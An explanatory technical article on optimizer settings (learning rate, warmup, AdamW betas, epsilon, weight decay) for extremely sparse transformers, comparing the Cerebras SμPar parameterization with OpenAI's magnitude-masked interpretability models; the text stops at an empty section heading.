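# Learning rate, warmup and Adam settings for training extremely sparse transformers

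## What is an extremely sparse transformer, and which optimizer settings matter?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It consists mostly of large matrices of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network affects another. In an ordinary (dense) transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so a single neuron can receive thousands of inputs. An extremely sparse transformer has the same layout, but training keeps almost all of its weights at exactly zero.

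Some researchers train sparse networks to save computation, since suitable hardware can skip multiplications by zero. Others want a network simple enough for a person to understand. Both groups usually train with AdamW, as do most developers of dense language models, and use settings that were tuned on dense models. Those settings work poorly on sparse models. For example, sparser models tend to need larger learning rates.

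Most of the direct evidence comes from two papers. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (Dey, Bergsma and Hestness, 2024) examines how the best settings change as a network gets sparser. It comes from Cerebras Systems, which makes chips that can exploit zeros. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse models that OpenAI trained in order to study their internal workings. In the sparsest of these models, about one weight in 1000 is nonzero.

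### Sparsity, density, L0 and mask

Take a weight matrix W that connects d_in inputs to d_out outputs. Its density ρ is the fraction of entries that are nonzero, and its sparsity s is the fraction that are zero, so s = 1 − ρ. L0 is the plain count of nonzero weights. A mask M is a matrix of the same shape as W, with a 1 wherever a weight may be nonzero and a 0 everywhere else. If X holds the signals coming into the layer, the layer computes

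$$Y = X\,(W \odot M)$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry.

At the extreme end, density is the more telling number. A move from 99% to 99.9% sparsity sounds minor, yet it cuts the density tenfold, and with it the number of inputs that a neuron reads, which is ρ × d_in on average. A neuron with 10,000 available inputs reads about 100 of them at 99% sparsity and about ten at 99.9%. (Usage wobbles in the literature. When Gao and colleagues write of "sub-1% sparsity levels" in a passage on hardware, they mean a density below 1%.)

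Density can also change while L0 stays the same. Doubling the width of a network at fixed L0 gives each matrix four times as many entries, so the density drops to a quarter. Twice as many neurons share the same number of nonzero weights, so each neuron has half as many inputs. Gao and colleagues scale their models this way. Under this scaling, a rule that sets the learning rate from L0 will give a different value from one that sets it from density.

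Weight sparsity differs from the sparsity of a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of many subnetworks. Most of that model's weights are unused for any one token, but nearly all are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class it as weight-dense.

Sparse activations differ from sparse weights because an activation, the signal a neuron gives off for a particular token, can be zero for one token and large for the next, while a zero weight is zero for every token. Gao and colleagues impose both kinds of sparsity. At many points inside the network, they keep only the quarter of the activations that are largest in absolute value. This is much milder than keeping one weight in 1000, but it still affects the optimizer. A weight's gradient (how fast and in which direction the training loss changes as the weight increases) is the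 activation at its input times the error signal at its output, summed over tokens. A weight whose input is usually zero therefore seldom receives any gradient, even if the weight itself is nonzero.

### What the zeros buy and what they cost

Gao and colleagues work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms that a trained network runs internally. This is difficult for dense networks. One common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a dense network packs the computations of a much larger, tidier network into too few neurons, so each neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. If each neuron has only a few connections, the network is less able to spread a concept across many places.

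To test whether this works, they wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they deleted parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of accuracy. They froze each deleted part at its average activation. They did the same to a dense model with an equal loss on its training text. The circuits from the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. Not every circuit is this simple. In the one that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without data from the task.

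They acknowledge that circuit size is a proxy for readability. A follow-up, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, tests readability more directly by checking whether single weights make sense over the whole training distribution instead of on one chosen task.

Gao and colleagues estimate that extremely sparse transformers need 100 to 1000 times the training and inference compute of dense models of comparable capability. Much of this gap comes from hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered without a pattern break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform roughly 989 trillion operations a second, against about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. But some of the inefficiency comes from optimization. The training procedure leaves many dead neurons, units that no longer contribute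 anything, and the researchers see considerable room for improvement there. The choice of optimizer settings therefore affects how capable a model can be for a given amount of compute, which is already the bottleneck.

### Two ways of choosing the mask

The two papers differ in almost everything besides the optimizer.

| | Static random mask (Cerebras) | Magnitude masking with annealing (OpenAI) |
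|---|---|---|
| Origin of the mask | A random draw before training | The largest weights in each matrix, chosen afresh after every AdamW step |
| Density during training | Constant | Falls from fully dense to the target, usually over the first half of training |
| Lowest density | 1 in 128 (99.2% sparsity) | About 1 in 1000 |
| Sparse parts | Projection matrices in the attention and feedforward blocks | All weights and biases, including token embeddings |
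| Typical model | GPT-like; the large-scale runs use 610 million parameters, 10 layers and a width of 2048 | GPT-2 style, 8 layers, width 2048 |
| Training text | SlimPajama, a general text corpus | Python code |
| Purpose | Stable and cheap tuning of sparse models | Readable circuits |

A static random mask makes the experiment simpler. Masked-out weights stay at zero throughout training, as if those connections never existed, so any change in the best learning rate comes from sparsity alone. Dey and colleagues could therefore derive how signals and updates shrink as density falls, and then check the derivation.

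Under magnitude masking, the size of a weight determines whether it is kept. The learning rate, epsilon and weight decay all change how large weights become and how fast, so they also influence which connections the finished network has. They can't do this under a static mask, because the connections are fixed. A result from one regime is therefore only a reasonable first guess for the other, particularly since the lowest densities in the two studies differ by a factor of almost eight.

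### The AdamW update

AdamW is a variant of Adam, the optimizer that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). It treats each weight separately. For a single weight w at training step t, with gradient g_t, the update runs:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

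$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t\lambda\,w_{t-1}$$

The first moment, m, is a running average of the gradient, and the second moment, v, is a running average of the squared gradient. Both start at zero, which makes them too small early in training, so m̂ and v̂ are versions corrected for this. The correction raises β1 and β2 to the power t, where t is the step number. The learning rate at step t is η_t. The constants β1 and β2 set how quickly the two averages discount older values, ε is a small constant in the denominator, and λ is the strength of weight decay.

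The fraction in the last line distinguishes Adam from plain gradient descent. If every gradient of a weight became 100 times larger, the numerator and the square root would both grow 100 times, so the step would stay the same as long as ε is negligible. Kingma and Ba show that, with ε at zero, a weight moves by at most roughly η in one step, except when its gradient is zero at almost every step.

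Each setting has its own job:

- The learning rate η sets how far a weight can move in one step.
- Warmup sets how long η takes to climb from near zero to its peak at the start of training.
- β1 sets how many past gradients go into the direction of the step, about ten when β1 is 0.9.
- β2 sets how many past squared gradients go into the scaling of the step, about 1000 when β2 is 0.999 and about 20 when it is 0.95.
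- ε sets the gradient size below which Adam stops enlarging the steps of weights with small gradients.
- λ sets how fast each weight shrinks toward zero when no gradient holds it up.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced the last term of the update, −η_tλw. Before then, common software added the decay to the gradient, so Adam divided it by √v too, and weights with large gradients decayed less than the rest. AdamW doesn't divide the decay by √v, so every weight decays by the same proportion.

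Copying a value of λ from one codebase to another can change the amount of weight decay, because implementations scale λ differently. In the original paper, the schedule scales the decay but the base learning rate does not. PyTorch's *AdamW* multiplies λ by the full learning rate, as in the equation above. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001, PyTorch's form shrinks a weight by 0.01% per step, while the original form, with its schedule multiplier at 1, would shrink it by 10%.

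### One training step with magnitude masking

Gao and colleagues leave AdamW itself alone and add an operation after it. One step of their training goes as follows.

1. The model reads a batch of text using its current, sparse weights. The backward pass then computes a gradient for every entry of every matrix, including the entries that are now zero. If the root-mean-square size of the gradient exceeds 1, the training code scales it down to 1.
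2. Adam updates m and v for every entry, again including the zeros.
3. AdamW changes every entry by the formula above. For a moment the matrices are dense again, because the masked-out weights have moved off zero.
4. In each matrix separately, the code ranks the entries by absolute value and selects the largest k. The number k follows from the density due at that point in training, and the fraction kept is the same in every matrix.
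5. It sets all other entries to zero, and the next step begins from there.

As an exception, the code keeps a weight if zeroing it would leave a neuron or an attention channel with fewer than four nonzero values. The researchers added this minimum to reduce the number of dead neurons, but it worsens the loss, and they are unsure whether they would use it again.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a matrix has four entries, 0.50, −0.30, 0 and 0, and may keep two. AdamW first updates them to 0.49, −0.28, 0.02 and −0.01. The selection then keeps 0.49 and −0.28 and resets the others to zero. The mask threshold, the absolute value of the smallest weight kept, is 0.28. The third weight loses its 0.02 and starts from zero again at the next step, so a masked-out weight cannot build up over many small updates. It returns only if a single update carries it past the threshold, or if the threshold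 falls far enough for a smaller update to do so.

A masked-out weight keeps its Adam moments when it is reset to zero. If its gradient keeps pointing the same way, it builds up a steady first moment m, and the optimizer pushes the weight in that direction at each step. Weight decay has no effect while the weight is masked, because it removes a tenth of a percent of the weight's value, and that value is zero.

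The optimizer therefore saves neither memory nor arithmetic during training. Gao and colleagues tried storing moments for only the most important entries, with the number stored set to a multiple of L0, but this noticeably hurt optimization at any useful multiple.

The density in item 4 starts at 1 and falls linearly, so the selection removes almost nothing early in training. The density usually falls over the first 50% of training, but the researchers found that extending this to 80% worked better for the largest and sparsest models.

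### The settings in use

The table sets the values that Gao and colleagues report next to the defaults in PyTorch.

| Setting | Weight-sparse models | PyTorch default |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | Swept for every experiment | 0.001 |
| Warmup | First 1% of training in most experiments | Not part of AdamW |
| β1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| β2 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| ε | 0.1 | 0.00000001 (1e-8) |
| Weight decay λ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

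Most of these settings are also common for dense language models. β1 is the default. The weight decay of 0.1 is ten times PyTorch's default, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as the typical value for language models.

Epsilon (ε) is the unusual setting. The common value of 1e-8 goes back to Kingma and Ba, and *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still describes ε as a term for numerical stability that keeps the division safe when v is close to zero. At 0.1, which is ten million times larger, ε also shortens the steps of any weight whose gradients are small.

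The entry for the learning rate gives no number because Gao and colleagues ran a new sweep for each experiment, training the same model several times at different rates and comparing the losses. They also multiply the usual warmup and decay schedule by 1/√L0, a factor that grows as more weights become zero. The other values are the ones they generally used, though the settings varied slightly between experiments run at different times.

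## Why do sparser models need larger learning rates?

A neuron in a sparse model has fewer weights, and Adam moves each weight by about the same distance per step whether the neuron has sixteen of them or two thousand. One training step therefore changes a sparse neuron's output less, and a larger learning rate makes up the difference. How much larger it should be depends on whether the weight changes push the output in the same direction or partly cancel.

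### Counting the inputs

Suppose neuron j reads n = ρ × d_in inputs. After one step, its output for a given token changes by

$$\Delta Y_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} X_k\,\Delta W_{kj}$$

where X_k is the signal at input k and ΔW_kj is the change in the weight on that input. If ε is negligible, Adam changes each weight by about η. (The true figure is usually somewhat lower. As Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, the gradient of a well-trained weight keeps changing sign, which makes m small compared with √v.) If the inputs have a typical size of 1, each term of the sum is about η, up or down.

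When all n terms have the same sign, they add up to about η × n. When the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is about η × √n, as in a random walk of n steps. So if the density ρ falls at a fixed width, the learning rate η has to grow as 1/ρ in the first case and as 1/√ρ in the second to keep the change in the output the same.

The argument assumes that this movement is the thing to hold constant. That is plausible, because the best learning rate of a dense model is already a compromise: larger steps make the outputs swing too far and smaller ones waste training time. For a width of 2048, the count gives:

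| Density | Inputs per neuron | Increase in η if contributions line up | Increase in η if they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2048 | 1× | 1× |
| 1/8 | 256 | 8× | 2.8× |
| 1/32 | 64 | 32× | 5.7× |
| 1/128 | 16 | 128× | 11× |
| 1/1024 | 2 | 1024× | 32× |

Dey and colleagues trained a model with a width of 2048 and a density of 1/128. Following standard practice, one version used a learning rate of 0.0002 at every density. Based on the number of remaining weights, the equivalent rate at 1/128 would be about 0.026 (128 times larger) if the weights' contributions all have the same direction, and about 0.0023 (√128 times larger) if they don't.

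### Why the contributions tend to line up

The update comes from the same kind of inputs that it will later act on. On a single token, the gradient of the weight from input k to neuron j is X_k × δ_j, where δ_j is the error signal at the neuron's output. Adam's very first step moves the weight by η against the sign of that gradient. If the model then reads the same token again, input k contributes

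$$X_k\,\Delta W_{kj} = -\eta\,|X_k|\,\mathrm{sign}(\delta_j)$$

The sign of X_k drops out because the update pushes the weights of positive and negative inputs in opposite directions, so every term moves the output in the same direction. With 16 inputs of size 1, the output moves by 16η. For an unrelated token, whose inputs have random signs, the same update would move the output by only about 4η.

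Real training falls between these cases. In Dey and colleagues' experiments, a batch holds about 262,000 tokens, so each update is a compromise among many tokens, and the next batch brings new text. But new text resembles old text, and even a weak resemblance has a large effect when there are many inputs, because the shared part of the sum grows as n while the random part grows as √n.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that each term has a systematic part of 0.1η and a random part of about η. With 2048 inputs, the systematic parts add up to 205η and the random parts to about 45η. With 16 inputs, they add up to 1.6η and about 4η. The typical total falls from about 210η to about 4.3η, so the learning rate should rise about 49-fold to compensate. A dense layer is close to the first case and a layer gets closer to the second as it becomes very sparse, so a single exponent may not hold over the whole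 range.

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) measured alignment in dense transformers during training. The measure is in effect the exponent with which a layer's output grows with its number of inputs, so it is 0.5 for random signs and 1 for full alignment. It starts at 0.5 because the initial weights are random, then varies considerably during training. In models with 1.9 billion parameters trained with Adam, it never rose above 0.8 in the feedforward layers. In the final layer, which turns the model's internal signals into predictions, it passed 0.9 early in training under some settings and later fell.

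These figures probably understate the alignment of a single update, because the measure uses the whole weight matrix, which includes what remains of its random initialization and the sum of all earlier updates. Everett and colleagues suggest that such a sum may align less with the data than each update does.

Their learning-rate sweeps are more directly relevant to the question. They trained models at fourteen widths, from 128 to 16,384, and scaled the hidden layers' learning rate as either 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the width because the models are dense. At each width, they searched for the best overall multiplier. If a scaling rule accounts for the effect of width, the best multiplier should be the same at every width.

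With the 1/n rule, the best multiplier barely changed with width in ordinary models, scaling as width to the power −0.05. With the 1/√n rule, the power was between −0.58 and −0.69, depending on the type of model, so the tuned multiplier roughly made up for the factor of 1/√n that the rule left out. Under both rules, the best learning rate for the hidden layers was approximately inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

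The difference between the two rules is much less clear in the losses. For the largest ordinary model, with 26.8 billion parameters, the loss was 2.572 with the 1/n rule and 2.575 with the 1/√n rule, and some other types of model did slightly better with 1/√n. A wrong exponent does harm when someone carries a learning rate over to another size without tuning, but it does little harm if they retune the multiplier at every size.

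### Do shrinking gradients explain it?

A common explanation is that sparse networks have smaller gradients, so they need a larger learning rate to produce updates of the same size. Two studies of pruning, which removes weights from a network in rounds and retrains it after each round, give this explanation. In *S-Cyc* (2021), more than 6% of the gradients in an unpruned network lay in the outer tails of the distribution, but fewer than 1% did after pruning had left 13.4% of the weights. The study concludes that the learning rate should rise to preserve the size of the updates. *Optimizing Learning Rate Schedules for Iterative Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports much the same pattern and argues that the gradients shrink because the network's internal signals shrink.

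The argument holds for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves a weight by the learning rate η times its gradient, so halving the gradient halves the step.

Adam divides the gradient by its own typical size, so halving the gradients leaves the step size unchanged. Xiao and colleagues give an example from models that add new connections during training. A weight that joins late, with both of its moments at zero, takes a first step of about 3.16η at PyTorch's default β1 and β2, regardless of the size of its gradient. Weak gradients therefore cannot be the reason that sparse models need larger learning rates when they are trained using Adam with a small ε.

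Dey and colleagues, who train with AdamW, offer a version of the common explanation for one of their results. They write that sparsity reduces "activation and gradient scales" and that a larger learning rate counteracts this. Under Adam, the gradient part of this explanation fails for the reason just given, but the activation part still holds. Adam normalizes the change in the weight, ΔW, but not the signal X that the weight multiplies, so if X shrinks, the same step changes the output less.

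And activations do shrink. With random initial weights of variance σ², Dey and colleagues derive the variance of a neuron's output as

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \rho\,d_{\mathrm{in}}\,\sigma^2\left(\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathbb{E}[X]^2\right)$$

The typical size of a layer's output falls as √ρ, where ρ is the density. At a density of 1/128, a layer's outputs start out about 11 times smaller than in the dense model, unless larger initial weights compensate. In a test of a two-layer transformer of width 2048, over ten training steps and ten random seeds, the average size of the activations in the attention and feedforward blocks dropped steadily as the density fell under standard practice.

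In a GPT-like transformer, the shrinkage caused by sparsity doesn't simply multiply from layer to layer, because each block starts by normalizing the signal, which gives the first matrix inputs of normal size. The second matrix in a feedforward block takes its inputs from the first without another normalization, so it has fewer inputs and each is smaller.

An ablation by Dey and colleagues suggests that the shrinking activations matter separately from the missing terms in the sum. The best learning rate still changed with sparsity when they only divided the learning rate by the density, and when they only enlarged the initial weights. It stayed steady only when they made both changes.

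Gradient size does come back into play when ε is large. For a weight with a steady gradient of size g, Adam's step is

$$\eta\,\frac{g}{g+\epsilon}$$

When a weight's gradient stays constant, Adam with ε at 1e-8 takes a step of almost exactly η unless the gradient is tiny. With ε at 0.1, the value that Gao and colleagues use, a gradient of 1 gives a step of 0.91η, a gradient of 0.1 gives 0.5η and a gradient of 0.01 gives 0.09η. Below that, halving the gradient nearly halves the step, as in SGD. Gao and colleagues also clip the gradient to a root-mean-square size of 1, which lowers large gradients but leaves small ones as they are. Weak gradients may therefore be part of the reason their sparser models need larger learning rates, at least for weights with gradients well below 0.1.

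The default ε isn't always small enough either. Everett and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gradients of a dense model with 1.2 billion parameters had shrunk to nearly 1e-8.

### What learning-rate sweeps found

Dey and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and a width of 4096 on 306 million tokens, at several sparsity levels and a range of peak learning rates. They ran each setting with three random seeds. The short runs and shallow model kept the sweep's compute manageable, but the setup is much smaller than that of a full-sized language model.

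The researchers first ran the sweep under the standard parameterization (SP), which keeps the same initial weight size and learning rate settings at every density. The best learning rate rose unevenly as the model got sparser, in a way they call somewhat unpredictable. They then tried the maximal update parameterization (μP), which adjusts the initial weights and the learning rate to a network's width. The best rate again rose with sparsity, but in more abrupt jumps. The rise makes sense because μP has no term for density, and the width was 4096 throughout.

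The direction of the effect is clear, but these sweeps alone don't show that the number of inputs causes it, because every increase in sparsity also raises the fraction of zeros and lowers the total number of nonzero weights.

A second experiment separates these possibilities. Dey and colleagues changed the width and density together, halving the density when the width doubled, for example, so that each neuron kept the same number of nonzero weights. As before, they used SP, a two-layer model, 306 million tokens and three seeds. This time the best learning rate stayed between 2⁻⁷ and 2⁻⁶ (about 0.008 and 0.016), and the curves of loss against learning rate roughly lined up.

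As the models became wider and sparser, the best learning rate stayed roughly the same, and so did only one other quantity, the number of nonzero weights per neuron. If the fraction of zeros set the best learning rate, the rate should have risen. Width alone can't explain the result, because the rate should then have fallen, as it does in dense models. The total number of nonzero weights can't explain it either, because that total doubled each time the width doubled.

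The more common way to scale sparse models is to hold the total number of nonzero weights roughly constant, which gives wider networks fewer inputs per neuron. In experiments that scaled models this way, the best learning rate under SP shifted again.

The experiment with a constant number of inputs can't separate the effect of fewer terms in the sum from the effect of smaller activations, since both depend on ρ × d_in, which stays constant. The ablation above is better evidence on that point. The experiment also can't distinguish 1/ρ from 1/√ρ, because both rules predict no change when the number of inputs doesn't change.

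### How large should the increase be?

Dey and colleagues state that the best learning rate tends to be inversely proportional to the number of weights per neuron, which is the 1/ρ rule. They support this with their own parameterization, SμPar, which builds in the 1/ρ factor and larger initial weights. Under SμPar, the best base learning rate stayed near 2⁻⁶ at every sparsity in the same sweep.

Xiao and colleagues, whose models change their connections during training, multiply the dense rate by a smaller factor, 1/√ρ. They justify this by the smaller number of inputs and cite μP, but the usual μP argument for Adam assumes that the inputs' contributions are aligned, which gives 1/ρ. The square root would follow if the contributions were independent. The team also wants the higher rate to offset a separate mechanism that slows down newly added weights, so the factor doesn't reflect density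 alone. Much of their analysis uses a density of one quarter, where 1/ρ is only twice 1/√ρ.

For the sparsest models, Gao and colleagues report that "smaller L0 requires larger lrs [learning rates]". The 1/√L0 factor in their schedule is proportional to 1/√ρ at a fixed width. The other sources agree that sparser models need larger learning rates, but this result is weak evidence for the exponent because Gao and colleagues ran a separate sweep for each experiment, which can compensate for an error in the rule.

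One good reason to distrust a simple extrapolation to densities near 1/1000 is that a step can become large compared with the weight itself. In the SP version of the 2048-wide model above, the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the dense learning rate of 0.0002 can change a typical weight by about 1% in a step. At a density of 1/128, the 1/ρ rule gives a learning rate of 0.026, so a single step could be larger than the weight. If the standard deviation of the initial weights also grows by 1/√ρ, to about 0.23, the step is about 11% of a typical weight, which is still 11 times the relative change in the dense model. This may be one reason why the best learning rate under SP doesn't rise smoothly as density falls.

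The derivation also relies on the law of large numbers, which is accurate when each neuron has many nonzero weights. Dey and colleagues note that training may behave differently when there are few. At a width of 2048 and a density of 1/1000, the average neuron has about two nonzero input weights. In the models of Gao and colleagues, at most about a quarter of the activations are nonzero, so such a neuron might receive no signal on many tokens.

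The average also describes those models poorly, because magnitude masking doesn't spread the connections evenly. Some neurons keep many. For example, the six channels of the bracket-counting circuit have about 47 each, counting both inputs and outputs. A neuron with dozens of live inputs needs a smaller increase in the learning rate than one with two, but both get the same η. If the neurons that contribute most to the model's performance have more inputs than average, the best learning rate for the whole model should rise more slowly with sparsity than its overall density would imply.

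## How does sparse maximal update parameterization set the learning rate from the density?

Sparse maximal update parameterization (SμPar) multiplies the learning rate of a layer with density ρ by 1/ρ and the standard deviation of its initial weights by 1/√ρ. It extends the maximal update parameterization (μP), which makes the corresponding corrections for a layer's width. Both sets of rules depend on how many nonzero weights feed each neuron.

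### What μP keeps constant

A parameterization is a set of rules for how the initial weights, learning rates and fixed multipliers change with a network's size. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, studied how networks train under different parameterizations as the width approaches infinity. Under the standard parameterization (SP) with a fixed learning rate, the signals inside the network during training grow without limit as the width increases. Making the learning rate proportional to 1/width prevents this, but then the internal features of a very wide network stay close to their random starting values.

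Yang and Hu derived μP as the rules that let every weight matrix change as much as possible without any signal blowing up. In their tests on networks with two hidden layers, trained to classify small images, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/width under SP and stayed constant under μP, as predicted.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022), a follow-up by Yang, Hu and colleagues, extended the rules to Adam and introduced μTransfer, a method of tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one. With settings from a 13-million-parameter model, the researchers beat the published results of BERT-large, which has 350 million parameters. With settings from a 40-million-parameter model, they beat those of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run.

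In the form that Dey and colleagues use, μP aims to keep three quantities at their typical size as the width changes:

- Y, the activations that a layer puts out
- ∇_X L, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input activations, which the backward pass hands to the layer below
- ΔY, the change in the layer's output that one weight update causes

"Typical size" means the size of a single entry in each of the three. It should be Θ(1) in the papers' notation, meaning it stays between two positive constants however wide the network gets. If each has about the same typical size at widths of 256 and 4096, the same base learning rate should suit both networks.

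For transformers trained with Adam, this last step rests on heuristic arguments and experiments. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes its proof as the first, but the proof covers only deep linear networks trained with plain gradient descent.

The rules for a hidden layer follow from the counting argument in the previous section. If a neuron has n inputs of size 1 and random initial weights with standard deviation σ, its output starts at about σ√n, and one step with learning rate η changes it by up to about ηn. To keep both constant as n grows, σ has to shrink as 1/√n and η as 1/n. In a dense network, n is the width.

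### From width to density

With a random mask, n is ρ × d_in on average. Dey and colleagues measure every change from a base model with known good settings, using a width multiplier and a density multiplier:

$$m_d = \frac{d_{\mathrm{in}}}{d_{\mathrm{in,base}}}, \qquad m_\rho = \frac{\rho}{\rho_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

They then work through the three quantities in turn.

**Forward pass.** The variance of a neuron's output at the start of training is proportional to ρ × d_in × σ², so it stays fixed if

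$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{base}}}{m_d\,m_\rho}$$

**Backward pass.** The gradient at an input is a sum over the neurons that the input feeds, of which there are ρ × d_out on average. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_X L) = \rho\,d_{\mathrm{out}}\,\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\nabla_Y L)$$

The choice of σ² above also keeps this variance fixed, provided that d_in and d_out grow by the same factor, as they usually do. This step treats the incoming gradients as independent of the weights, though Dey and colleagues acknowledge that the two are somewhat correlated even at initialization.

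**Weight update.** Write Adam's step for a weight as ηU, where U is the ratio of the averaged gradient to its typical size. The expected change in the output is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta Y] \to \eta\,\rho\,d_{\mathrm{in}}\,\mathbb{E}[X\,U] \qquad \text{as } \rho\,d_{\mathrm{in}} \to \infty$$

Since X and U are correlated, the expectation isn't zero. The sum therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs, and the learning rate that holds it constant is

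$$\eta = \frac{\eta_{\mathrm{base}}}{m_d\,m_\rho}$$

For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rule is η_base/m_ρ, with no factor for width. SGD doesn't normalize the gradient, and under μP the gradient of a hidden weight already shrinks as 1/width, which cancels the growth in the number of terms. There is no such cancellation for density, so the rule still includes m_ρ.

Since m_d × m_ρ is just the ratio of n to its value in the base model, the Adam rules also take a simpler form:

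$$\eta = \eta_{\mathrm{base}}\,\frac{n_{\mathrm{base}}}{n}, \qquad \sigma = \sigma_{\mathrm{base}}\sqrt{\frac{n_{\mathrm{base}}}{n}}$$

The hidden layers' settings stay the same when n does, which is why the best learning rate under SP barely changed when Dey and colleagues kept n constant.

The derivation applies to one layer at a time, so if layers have different densities, each needs its own learning rate and initial weight size.

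### Which layers the density affects

The table gives the rules as Dey and colleagues implement them for Adam. The multipliers α_input and α_output are constants to tune on the base model, and d_head is the width of one attention head.

| | SP | μP | SμPar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, initial variance | σ²_base | σ²_base | σ²_base |
| Embedding, learning rate | η_base | η_base | η_base |
| Embedding, multiplier on its output | 1 | α_input | α_input |
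| Hidden matrices, initial variance | σ²_base | σ²_base/m_d | σ²_base/(m_d m_ρ) |
| Hidden matrices, learning rate | η_base | η_base/m_d | η_base/(m_d m_ρ) |
| Final prediction scores, multiplier | 1 | α_output/m_d | α_output/m_d |
| Attention scores, divided by | √d_head | d_head | d_head |

SμPar differs from μP only in the two rows for the hidden matrices, which are the only parameters that Dey and colleagues make sparse. Embeddings, biases and layer normalization stay dense, so they keep their μP settings. The optimizer therefore needs a separate parameter group for the hidden matrices, with its own learning rate.

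Gao and colleagues also make the embeddings and biases sparse, which SμPar has no rule for. Dey and colleagues advise anyone who sparsifies other layers to review them separately.

The factor of 1/ρ corrects for sums that shrink as density falls, and a token embedding has no such sum. The model looks up a single row of the table for each token, so each output channel receives at most one weight at any density. The matrix that produces the final scores does sum over the whole width, so there would be a case for applying the factor to it if it were sparse.

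### A worked case

Dey and colleagues took their base settings from a dense model with 39 million parameters, 24 layers and a width of 256. They trained it on 800 million tokens with 350 random combinations of learning rate, standard deviation of the initial weights and the two multipliers. The best combination had a learning rate of 0.0162 and a standard deviation of 0.0867.

Suppose the target model has a width of 2048 and a density of 1/128. Then m_d is 8 and m_ρ is 1/128, so their product is 1/16. A neuron has 256 inputs in the base model and 16 in the target model. The hidden layers' learning rate becomes 0.0162 × 16 = 0.259, and their initial standard deviation becomes 0.0867 × 4 = 0.347.

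The next table compares this with the other two parameterizations at the same width and density. The SP row uses the values from the large-scale test described below. For inputs of size 1, the last two columns show the typical size of a neuron's output at the start of training (σ√n) and the most one step can change it if all contributions have the same sign (ηn).

| | Learning rate (hidden) | Initial σ (hidden) | Initial output | Largest change per step |
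|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, width 256, dense | 0.0162 | 0.087 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| Target, SP | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| Target, μP | 0.0020 | 0.031 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Target, SμPar | 0.259 | 0.347 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

By design, SμPar reproduces the base model's values in the last two columns exactly. μP sets the learning rate as if the target were a dense network of width 2048, so it cuts the rate to an eighth even though only 16 of the 2048 inputs remain.

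A learning rate of 0.259 is 128 times the μP value and about 1300 times the SP value. It also makes steps large compared with the weights, the side effect described in the previous section. A full step is 19% of the typical initial weight in the base model and 75% in the sparse target.

### Does the best learning rate stay put?

In the previous section's sweep, the best base learning rate under SμPar stayed near 2⁻⁶ (about 0.0156) at all seven sparsity levels from 0 to 98.4%. This is close to the value Dey and colleagues had found on the small dense model, even though the sweep's model had two layers instead of 24 and a width of 4096 instead of 256. However, the sweep did not test models with fewer than 64 inputs per neuron.

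Dey and colleagues also swept the size of the initial weights at the same width, using runs of only 100 steps because models with badly chosen initial weights tend to become unstable later. The best value stayed the same across sparsity levels under SμPar but varied under SP and μP, with abrupt jumps under μP. They attribute the jumps to the embeddings staying dense, so that embedding signals dominate as the hidden layers get sparser and their signals shrink.

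The ten-step measurements fit this account. Under SμPar, density had little effect on the average activation size, down to the lowest density tested, 1/16.

Several earlier studies had proposed larger initial weights for sparse networks, but the ablation in the previous section showed that correcting only the initial weights or only the learning rate is not enough. When Dey and colleagues added just one of these corrections to μP, the best initial weight size also kept changing with sparsity.

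The formulas suggest why both changes are needed. Larger initial weights alone give the signals the right starting size, but each step then changes them too little. A larger learning rate alone gives the right steps for inputs of normal size, but some layers receive shrunken inputs, and the first few updates overwhelm the initial weights. *Tensor Programs V* argues more generally that, when width changes, any one setting transfers only if all of them are rescaled correctly.

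The experiment that held the total number of nonzero weights roughly constant used widths of 768, 1088, 1536 and 2176, with sparsities of 0%, 50%, 75% and 87.5% respectively. The number of inputs per neuron therefore fell from 768 to 272. Only SμPar kept the best learning rate stable and improved the loss with each increase in width.

In a related test, Dey and colleagues scaled up a model of 111 million parameters in the same way and found that the version with 87.5% sparsity used twice the training compute of the dense one for nearly the same loss. The wider model's attention and embeddings are dense operations, which take more compute as the width grows.

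### How much does the loss improve?

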